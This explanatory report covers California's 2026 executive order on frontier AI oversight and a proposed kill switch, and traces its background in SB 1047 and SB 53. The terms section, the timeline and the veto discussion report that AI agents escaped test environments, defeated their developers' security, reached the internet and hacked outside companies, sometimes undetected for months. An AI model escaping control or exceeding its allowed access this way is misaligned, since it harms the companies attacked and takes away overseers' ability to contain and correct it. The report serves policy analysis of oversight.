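# Newsom's September 2026 executive order on frontier AI oversight and an AI kill switch

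## What the order is and what a governor's order can do

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, on 18 September 2026. He directed the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to start putting two new laws on outside AI auditors into practice, with deadlines of 1 May 2027 for one and 1 December 2027 for the other. He also directed GovOps to consult the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and national experts, and to send him recommendations by 16 November 2026 on at least four possible changes to state law. These would place auditors inside the largest AI companies, make outsiders verify the safety documents those companies file, require a "kill switch" for shutting down the most powerful models, and widen the list of incidents that companies must report.

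The order did not require any company to build a kill switch or do anything else, though some headlines suggested it did. Cirrone's (2026) Fox Business article on the signing, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*, used the word "mandate" in its headline, but its own summary called the switch "proposed". Kuang (2026), writing for CalMatters, correctly described the order's contents as recommendations, but the headline, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, called them rules. CBS News put it most plainly in the one-line description of *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), which said the order "does not require a shutoff yet".

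Newsom's staff added to the confusion about the kill switch. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), a press release the governor's office issued five days after the signing, has a subtitle about "advancing creation of a 'kill switch'" but later lists the switch among "proposals under consideration". The second phrase fits the signed order better, because Newsom asked GovOps about the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of changing the law, which leaves open whether a kill switch would work.

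### The powers of a California governor

Newsom could hardly have imposed a kill switch by executive order even if he had wanted to. The standard account of a governor's power to issue orders comes from the state's attorney general. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992), on whether an insurance task force had to meet in public, quotes the office's 1980 analysis of executive orders. In that analysis, the state constitution gives the governor the "supreme executive power" and the duty to see that officials carry out the laws faithfully, and a statute adds that the governor supervises the official conduct of executive officers. A governor may therefore tell those officers, in writing, how to enforce a law. But the constitution also forbids anyone who holds one of the three powers of government to exercise another, except where it expressly allows this, so the governor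 "may not invade the province of the Legislature" and cannot change what an existing statute does.

Although an attorney general's opinion does not bind the courts, this one rests on the constitution's text and a 1909 California Supreme Court decision. Newsom's September order stays well within the limits the opinion describes. It tells an agency to carry out two statutes, sets dates for the work, and has the agency consult experts. Governors have long used orders to gather advice. In 1978, after voters passed the property-tax measure Proposition 13, the governor used one to set up a Commission on Government Reform.

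Even the order's deadlines have force only inside the executive branch. Under a closing clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the state or its officers. If GovOps had missed the November deadline, Newsom could have complained, but a campaign group could not have sued under the order.

A governor can affect private companies indirectly by pressing an agency to write binding regulations that the Legislature has already authorised. Newsom asked for "amendments to existing state laws", which suggests that such regulations would not have been enough here.

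This boundary was disputed in 2016, when the Legislature's top attorney, Diane Boyer-Vine, reviewed an order by Governor Jerry Brown on greenhouse gas emissions. CalWatchdog's *Legislature challenges legality of Brown's greenhouse gas emissions order* (2016) reports that she considered setting a statewide emissions limit a fundamental policy decision "that only the Legislature can make". She added that the Legislature could not give the governor sole authority over the question. The state's Air Resources Board defended the order. But if a statewide emissions limit is a fundamental policy decision, a duty on companies to be able to shut down their products probably is too.

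Orders about the state's own workforce can also need the Legislature's approval. In December 2008, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered most executive-branch workers to take two days of unpaid leave a month. The state Supreme Court later upheld the order because the Legislature had ratified it, as the appeal judges recounted in *Brown v. Chiang* (2011).

Once a governor proclaims a state of emergency, however, the Emergency Services Act lets him use the state's "police power", the general power to make rules for public health and safety. The leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *Newsom v. Superior Court of Sutter County* (2021). Two legislators, James Gallagher and Kevin Kiley, had sued over a pandemic order on how counties should run the November 2020 election. The trial judge barred Newsom from changing statutes by emergency order, noting that he had already issued more than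 50 orders that did so. The appeal judges reversed that ruling. They held that the Legislature may give a governor this power because the Act has a purpose that guides its use and a safeguard against abuse. Under the Act, the governor must end the emergency as soon as conditions allow, the Legislature can end it at any time by resolution, and the orders lapse when it ends.

Not every lawyer finds this comfortable. SCOCAblog's *The Governor's Powers Under the Emergency Services Act*, a legal commentary, points out that no express provision of the state constitution resembles the Act's grant of legislative power. In any case Newsom did not call on the Act in September 2026. He signed the order under his general authority and proclaimed no emergency, so nobody had to decide whether misbehaving software could count as one. (The attorney general whose office defended Newsom's emergency powers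 in the election case was Xavier Becerra, who is now governor-elect and will inherit them.)

### Newsom's earlier AI orders

Newsom had issued three earlier orders on AI, all within the same limits. The first, issued on 6 September 2023, concerned the state's own use of AI. In response, agencies wrote guidelines for buying AI products and judging their effects on vulnerable communities, and started pilot projects in public services.

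The second order, of 30 March 2026, came closest to regulating companies, and did so through state purchasing. According to the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, GovOps was to plan a contracting process that vets AI suppliers on their safeguards against illegal content, biased models and civil rights violations. Fredly (2026), in *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*, reported that agencies had 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies seeking state business. A big customer can get a lot from its suppliers this way, but a company that sells nothing to California can ignore the order. The headline problem had already appeared in the spring, when CBS News' headline on the March order mentioned "new AI regulations on businesses" but not state contracts.

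The third order, *Executive Order N-6-26* of 21 May 2026, dealt with AI and jobs. Newsom gave the labour agency 180 days to recommend changes to the state's law on advance notice of layoffs, and the employment department 90 days to launch a public dashboard of AI's effects on employment. He also asked GovOps for options to steer AI towards the public good, possibly including a mandatory programme to direct part of AI companies' revenue to it. As with the kill switch, he could not enact such a programme himself. The order uses "shall" for state agencies but "are requested to" for universities, which answer to their own governing boards.

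### The terms in the debate

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do. SB 53, a California law from 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, the process in which a model learns from data. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would need just under four months to reach it. The threshold is partly meant to cover only the few organisations that can afford this much computing.

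The *developer* is the company that trains the model, not the businesses that build products on it. California law has a separate category for *large frontier developers*, which train frontier models and have revenue above $500 million a year. Newsom's proposal to put auditors inside companies applied to this group.

An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, so it can carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent can take harmful actions itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if a person acts on it. Newsom wrote in the preamble to the September order that agents had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". Kuang identified the developers as OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the agents had broken out of testing environments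 and reached the open internet.

A *safety framework* is the document in which a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, such as the risk that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon. Its weakness is that the company both writes the document and judges whether it has kept to it. An *outside audit* addresses this by having somebody independent of the company check its claims against the evidence, as in a financial audit. In California's scheme, the auditor may be an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a body that the state has approved to assess AI models and companies for safety risks.

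People use "kill switch" to mean two things. *Shutdown capability* is a developer's tested technical ability to stop a model from running, and *shutdown authority* is a government's legal power to order the developer to stop it. The September order was about capability. Newsom asked whether the law should require "the creation of a 'kill switch'", with an IVO continually checking that it works, but he did not ask who should be able to order its use.

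The recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November with the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), introduced the proposed shutdown authority. The proposal would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

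A law could provide for a company's capability to shut down its model or the state's authority to order a shutdown without the other, but each would be weak alone. Without state authority, the company decides when things are bad enough to stop, and it loses money by stopping. If the company lacks the capability, officials may order a shutdown that its engineers cannot carry out, for example because copies of the model are running on machines the company does not control.

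### Why California's rules matter elsewhere

California's AI rules can affect more developers than most other states' rules could, because so many developers are based there. In the September order, Newsom put the number at 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, though his office had said 33 in March and May. The count excludes publicly traded Californian companies such as Google, Apple and Nvidia. According to the March release, companies in the San Francisco Bay Area received 51% of the funding for American AI start-ups on Carta, a platform for managing company shares, between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025.

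These are the governor's numbers about his own state, and the order cites no source for the ranking. The count is also a rough measure here, since most of the 50 companies probably don't train frontier models. It matters more that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose agents prompted the concern, are both headquartered in San Francisco. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to make a separate version for California. If state law changes how the company tests or contains a model, customers in Ohio and Germany will probably get the same model.

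The lack of a federal law adds to the effect. Kuang judged federal regulation unlikely because President Donald Trump is intent on speeding up AI development. Newsom released the November recommendations in Washington, D.C. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he called on Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor for national rules.

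### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a bill with shutdown and audit rules for the largest AI models.
- **June 2025:** A group of experts whom Newsom convened after the veto publishes its report on guardrails for frontier AI.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- **Summer 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic agents that escaped test environments and attacked outside companies become national news.
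- **Early September 2026:** Newsom signs two laws on AI auditors, one of them SB 813, which sets up the state's approval of IVOs.
- **18 September 2026:** Newsom signs Executive Order N-9-26.
- **18 November 2026:** Newsom publishes the GovOps recommendations, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond".
- **19 November 2026:** Newsroom America reports Governor-elect Becerra's pledge to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027.

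## 2024: the shutdown and audit rules in the bill Newsom vetoed

Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch two years before he asked for advice on one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Both houses passed it in the last days of August 2024. Wiener's office reported votes of 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

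### The models it covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered" model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also become the developer of a covered model by fine-tuning somebody else's (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million.

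GovOps would have revised both computing thresholds every year, starting by January 2027. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

No model was big enough to be covered when the Legislature debated the bill. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power required. It also warned that if computing became so cheap that a 10^26 training run cost less than $100 million, the bill would not cover such models, however dangerous, until the Legislature changed the cost threshold.

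### What "full shutdown" meant

The bill required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and all "derivatives" the developer controlled.

Derivatives included exact copies, copies modified without fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software, so an agent that a company built from its own model would have counted. Fine-tuned copies below the 3 × 10^25 threshold also counted, but the final wording seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it includes them only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out cheaper versions that the company made and ran itself. The June draft had no such condition.

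The bill did not define "controlled". A company clearly controls a model that it runs on its own servers, but not a copy that a stranger has downloaded to a machine in another country. Lawyers would have had to argue over the cases in between, such as a copy that a business customer runs under contract in a data centre the customer rents.

If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud company operating the computing cluster would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models. This would have provided a second way to stop a model if its developer could not or would not act.

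SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models but left the decision to them. Each developer had to describe in a written safety protocol the conditions under which it would do so. No state official could order a shutdown. The June draft had let courts order a shutdown, or the deletion of a model, in response to harm or an imminent threat. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Nathan Calvin for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the later amendments stopped naming these remedies. A judge could still have granted an injunction or "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a court-ordered shutdown remained possible.

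The June draft would also have set up a Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on which AI events were likely to qualify as a state of emergency. The August amendments removed both the division and the guidance. Newsom's 2026 order did not address whether an AI failure can be a state of emergency.

Shutting down a model can do harm if a hospital or an electricity grid depends on it. One sentence in the bill required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. The bill did not specify how to weigh that risk against the danger of leaving the model running, or require the developer to warn anyone first.

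### Audits, incident reports and penalties

The bill centred on a safety protocol, in which a developer had to explain how it would test a model for the risk of "critical harm" and what safeguards it would use, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had followed them. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision; or other harms of similar gravity. The developer had to review the protocol every year and publish a version with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

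The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or one of its derivatives would cause or materially enable critical harm. Developers could have used such a model only for training, testing and legal compliance.

The bill also required the developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was meeting these duties, including the shutdown duty. The auditor was to see unredacted documents, list any violations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer was then to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. GovOps would have written binding rules for auditors, but these were not due until January 2027, so the first year's audits might have gone ahead without them.

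The bill would have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Incidents included a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) and a critical failure of the controls on it. But an event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so it would have been debatable whether developers had to report an agent that broke out of a test environment and did modest damage.

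The attorney general would have enforced these rules through civil lawsuits. A first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30%, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model that barely met the cost test. These fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury or property damage, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that never built a shutdown capability and had no accident would have risked an injunction but probably not a fine.

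### Who was for it and who was against

Most of the big companies the bill would have covered opposed it. *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Kohler's (2024) overview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI had mobilised against it, arguing that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. CalMatters (2024) reported that the start-up incubator Y Combinator also opposed the bill, and TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported the same of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

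In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate AI. It said that weapons risks were a matter of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That was a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons risks, but it did not address shutdowns or audits.

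Anthropic, by contrast, narrowly favored the bill after getting roughly half of what it wanted in amendments. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Its remaining concerns included the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, the short deadline for incident reports, and the possibility that badly written state rules would divert audits from the core safety questions. In the letters they sent in the bill's last weeks, neither of the two San Francisco companies whose agents would cause alarm in 2026 objected to having to build a kill switch.

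Researchers were also split over the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI, supported it, as did the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the four called it the "bare minimum", since it required no licence and relied on companies' own assessments of risk. They also replied to the warning that companies would leave, saying that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever their headquarters were. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, and Andrew Ng opposed the bill. Ng told Fortune (2024) in July that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but this was not one of them.

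The bill divided Newsom's own party. Democrats controlled the Legislature that passed it, but eight of California's Democratic members of Congress wrote to him opposing it. Fortune (2024) reported in late August that Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed the bill, and that Elon Musk had unexpectedly supported it, calling it a "tough call". Some people who wanted regulation were unhappy because they thought the amendments had weakened the bill. The final version required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide the "reasonable assurance" of safety required in earlier drafts.

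### The fight over open-weight models

The kill switch mostly troubled people who cared about open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so a duty to be able to shut them all down would amount to a ban on publishing.

Li (2024) predicted in a Fortune opinion piece that the switch would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would not build on software that somebody might delete. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, similarly wrote in a letter that no entrepreneur would build a product around a system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

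The bill never went as far as Li feared, especially in its final version. Before the June hearing, the draft's shutdown duty covered all copies on machines belonging to the developer or to anyone operating a large computing cluster, with an exception for some licensed copies that business groups found hard to interpret. The Assembly committee limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, and its staff wrote that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". *Dear Fei-Fei*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, made the same point in response to Li. In fairness to Li, when she wrote in early August, the phrase "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives. The final text applied it to the original model as well.

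Lofgren's argument about entrepreneurs is weak for a different reason. Thousands of businesses already build on models that OpenAI or Anthropic run on their own servers, even though either company could withdraw its models at any time.

The open-weight camp had a better argument about responsibility. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that their models' derivatives did not cause catastrophes, but strangers can easily alter an open-weight model. The committee's staff thought this was a serious problem. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, while the company's guidance implied that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour with about 200,000, one 65-millionth of that amount. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that developers of open models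 could not possibly track other people's changes or ensure that an "off switch" worked.

Under the August amendments, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties under the bill, and the original developer would have been responsible for a harm only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" it. Even with these limits, a cautious company might have decided not to publish its weights. Bengio could accept that outcome because he regards some harms from open models as irreversible. Lofgren objected and cited a July 2024 federal report that had advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them.

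But because the duty covered only models the developer controlled, a "full shutdown" of a model with public weights would stop the developer's own copies and leave everyone else's running. In a second letter, written after the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) added that a model published in another state would still reach Californians over the internet. They meant this as a reason to leave the matter to the federal government, but it also shows that any shutdown law, state or federal, can do little about weights that are already public.

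### The veto message

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate and questioned whether anyone yet knew enough to write such a law. He did not mention the shutdown duty, the audits or open-weight models. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, and he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

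His main objection was that the bill judged a model by its size and cost and ignored how and where people used it. He said it did not consider whether a system operated in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. The bills he signed were consistent with this objection. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) counts 17 AI bills signed in the previous 30 days, many of them about particular uses such as sexual deepfakes and election advertising.

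Judging a model by its use makes sense for those harms, because a small model that screens job applicants can discriminate as badly as a large one. It makes less sense for the harms in SB 1047, because the same general-purpose model can write a birthday poem for one person and malware for another, and its developer can't know in advance what people will ask for. The risk there depends on what the model can do. Computing power is a crude guide to that, but the developer at least knows the figure before training starts.

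The incidents of 2026 make this objection look even weaker. The agents that alarmed the public had broken out of testing environments, as Kuang reported. Nobody had deployed them in a power station or a bank. A law that applied only to high-risk uses would probably have missed them, whereas SB 1047's shutdown duty applied before training began. The argument about use therefore fails as a reason not to require a kill switch, though it still matters in deciding when to use one. A full shutdown stops a hospital's software as well as trivial uses like writing birthday poems, so whoever orders it needs to know who depends on the model. SB 1047's one sentence on critical infrastructure gave little guidance on this.

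Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. He may have been right, and a 2026 kill switch requirement limited to the most powerful models would miss them too. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an early version of the bill covered some models below the computing threshold. But the danger from small models is a reason to add a rule for them, not to leave large models without one. Newsom himself accepted a threshold of 10^26 operations when he signed SB 53 a year later.

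Newsom's warning that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" was a stronger point. He was thinking of the small models, but of everything in his message, this phrase best fits the kill switch. An agent that gets onto the internet is usually still running on machines its developer controls, so the developer can stop it. If the agent or a thief has copied the weights elsewhere, the switch can't stop every copy. People who hear that the state has required a "kill switch" may well assume that it can. This objection still applies fully in 2026. The best answer is for an outsider to test the switch regularly and for the state to be honest about what the switch can't do.

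Newsom's argument that regulation should "keep pace with the technology itself" was weaker, because the bill let companies write their own protocols and had GovOps update the computing thresholds every year. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, replied that the safeguards mostly required companies to have a policy, publish it and follow it. A requirement that companies be able to shut down a model should go out of date more slowly than most rules, because it specifies the result and leaves the method to the engineers. Detailed rules for testing the switch could go out of date, so Anthropic's concern about rigid audit requirements still applies to them.

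Newsom's veto message mentioned only in passing that the bill might curtail innovation. Anthropic had judged that companies like itself could manage the burden. Building a switch is probably cheap for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but using it costs money. The innovation objection therefore has little force against requiring companies to have a switch, and more against letting officials order a shutdown.

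Newsom's remaining objection was about evidence. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what the systems can do and how fast they are improving. This was a respectable position in September 2024, because no covered model existed. But Anthropic had told him a month earlier that serious misuse might be one to three years away, and waiting for proof can mean waiting until an accident has done harm. By September 2026 he had evidence that models could escape their developers' limits but still lacked evidence that a kill switch would work, and his order asked for advice on that question.

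Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Newsom announced the same day that three experts would help the state develop guardrails: Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Li, who seven weeks earlier had called the kill switch devastating. SB 53, the law that followed their work, did not require a kill switch, as Bennett (2025) noted in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* while the bill was still in committee.

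## 2025: a transparency law without shutdown or audit duties

The three experts Newsom named on the day of the veto, Chayes, Cuéllar and Li, led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments until 8 April, and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June. The group reviewed the evidence for Newsom and set out principles for lawmakers, but took no position on any bill.

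### What the experts recommended

The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so the state should require them to share that knowledge and should verify what they share. As a warning, it cited the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

The group recommended that outsiders assess the models to verify what companies disclose. Bennett quoted its reasoning at length in his July 2025 analysis for the Assembly's privacy committee. The group argued that even an honest developer does not fully understand a technology this new, so it can disclose only the risks it has noticed. Thousands of outsiders with varied backgrounds may notice others, and they have no commercial reason to keep quiet. People who commented on the draft replied that outside assessment was immature,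 since it had no agreed testing standards and evaluators struggled to get access to the models.

The group also favoured an incident-reporting system that would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. It suggested protecting employees who report dangerous conduct even when that conduct is legal. For example, a company may not be breaking any law if it releases a model without the tests its own policy requires.

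The experts' main recommendations did not include a kill switch. When Bennett compared SB 53 with their report topic by topic, he quoted them on disclosure, audits, incident reports and whistleblowers, but cited nothing on shutdown. This is unsurprising, since the group included Li and mostly offered principles rather than specific rules.

The draft had pleased people on both sides of the fight over SB 1047. CalMatters reported praise from Wiener and from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Jonathan Mehta Stein, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that it mainly told California to wait and see. His complaint was fair, since by CalMatters' summary the draft only asked lawmakers to consider rules on whistleblowers and to evaluate whether they needed a way for companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government. Wiener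 went further and wrote whistleblower protection and incident reporting into his next bill.

### Who SB 53 covers

That bill, SB 53, expanded as it moved through the legislature. In July 2025 its official subject was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", although Wiener had already added disclosure rules. Newsom signed it into law as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

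The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its cost test. It also covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much computing power, and the developer's later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In September 2025 the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, counted five companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

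The revenue test went against the working group's advice. The group had cautioned against thresholds based on company size because a small firm can build an influential and risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this warning in a letter opposing the bill unless lawmakers amended it.

The Act partly meets the objection by giving smaller frontier developers some basic duties. But its section on fines mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller company could apparently ignore most of those duties without risking a fine under the Act. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can change them.

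### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around human oversight.

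The risks in question are catastrophic ones. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
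- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The Act sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, so a company with weak ones could comply by describing them honestly. Breaking its own framework is a violation, but a company that finds a commitment inconvenient can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

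When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only give the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Both kinds of company may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see unredacted documents, but SB 53 has no such provision.

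A company does not need to produce a transparency report for a model it does not release. Instead, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The July version would have required companies to publish these assessments. Under the final Act, the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so the public learns least about unreleased models. The trade groups worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal even the summaries from Cal OES. The Act addresses this reasonable concern by limiting access to staff who need to know.

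Finally, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith.

### Incident reports, whistleblowers and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for every incident. The Act's definition of an incident, which in most cases requires that somebody has already been hurt, matters more than the longer deadline.

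The trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. But the first report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The company can amend it later. Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review the companies' reports and may review the public's. From 2027, it must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year. It may also let companies meet a federal reporting standard instead, if it is at least as strict.

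The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may go to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. As the working group advised, the danger need not involve anything illegal. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

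Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. The final amendments removed protection for contractors. This was a bad cut, because companies often hire outsiders to attack a model and find its weaknesses, and those outsiders may be the first to see a problem.

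Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure and reporting rules, by suing for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version allowed $10 million. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an incident that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 per death, which is a little misleading because the fine punishes a failure to disclose, report or follow a framework, and the company could still be liable for the deaths under other laws. But $1 million is tiny for companies of this size, and bad publicity probably deters them more.

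### CalCompute

SB 53 also revived CalCompute, SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster. University researchers can't afford the computing power that large developers use, so they struggle to study frontier models independently. The Act creates a 14-member consortium within GovOps, drawn from universities, labour groups, public-interest groups and technical experts, to design the cluster and report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. The University of California would run it if possible. None of this takes effect until lawmakers fund it, and GovOps estimated that the planning alone would cost $2.5 million.

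### How the audits and the shutdown disclosure disappeared

SB 53 nearly included audits. On 16 July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee added them despite opposition from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer was following its safety protocol (the earlier name for the framework) and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The committee chose 2030 to give the auditing industry four years to grow. Bennett compared letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. The developer would have kept the full report and sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days.

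Legislators had removed the audit requirement from SB 53 by early September 2025. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides privately which bills reach the floor, released the bill on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Dozens more changes followed on 5 September. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the removal of the audits first among the changes but gives no date for it.

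Legislators most likely removed the audit requirement on 29 August. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September text, repeats all six additions from the privacy committee's July list except the audits.

According to the same committee analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Wiener's spokesman told the Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had joined the discussions, but the senator's office would not say who had asked for which edit. The shortage of auditors can't fully explain the deletion, because the 2030 start date had already allowed for it. More likely, some companies did not want audits at all, and Wiener needed a bill Newsom would sign.

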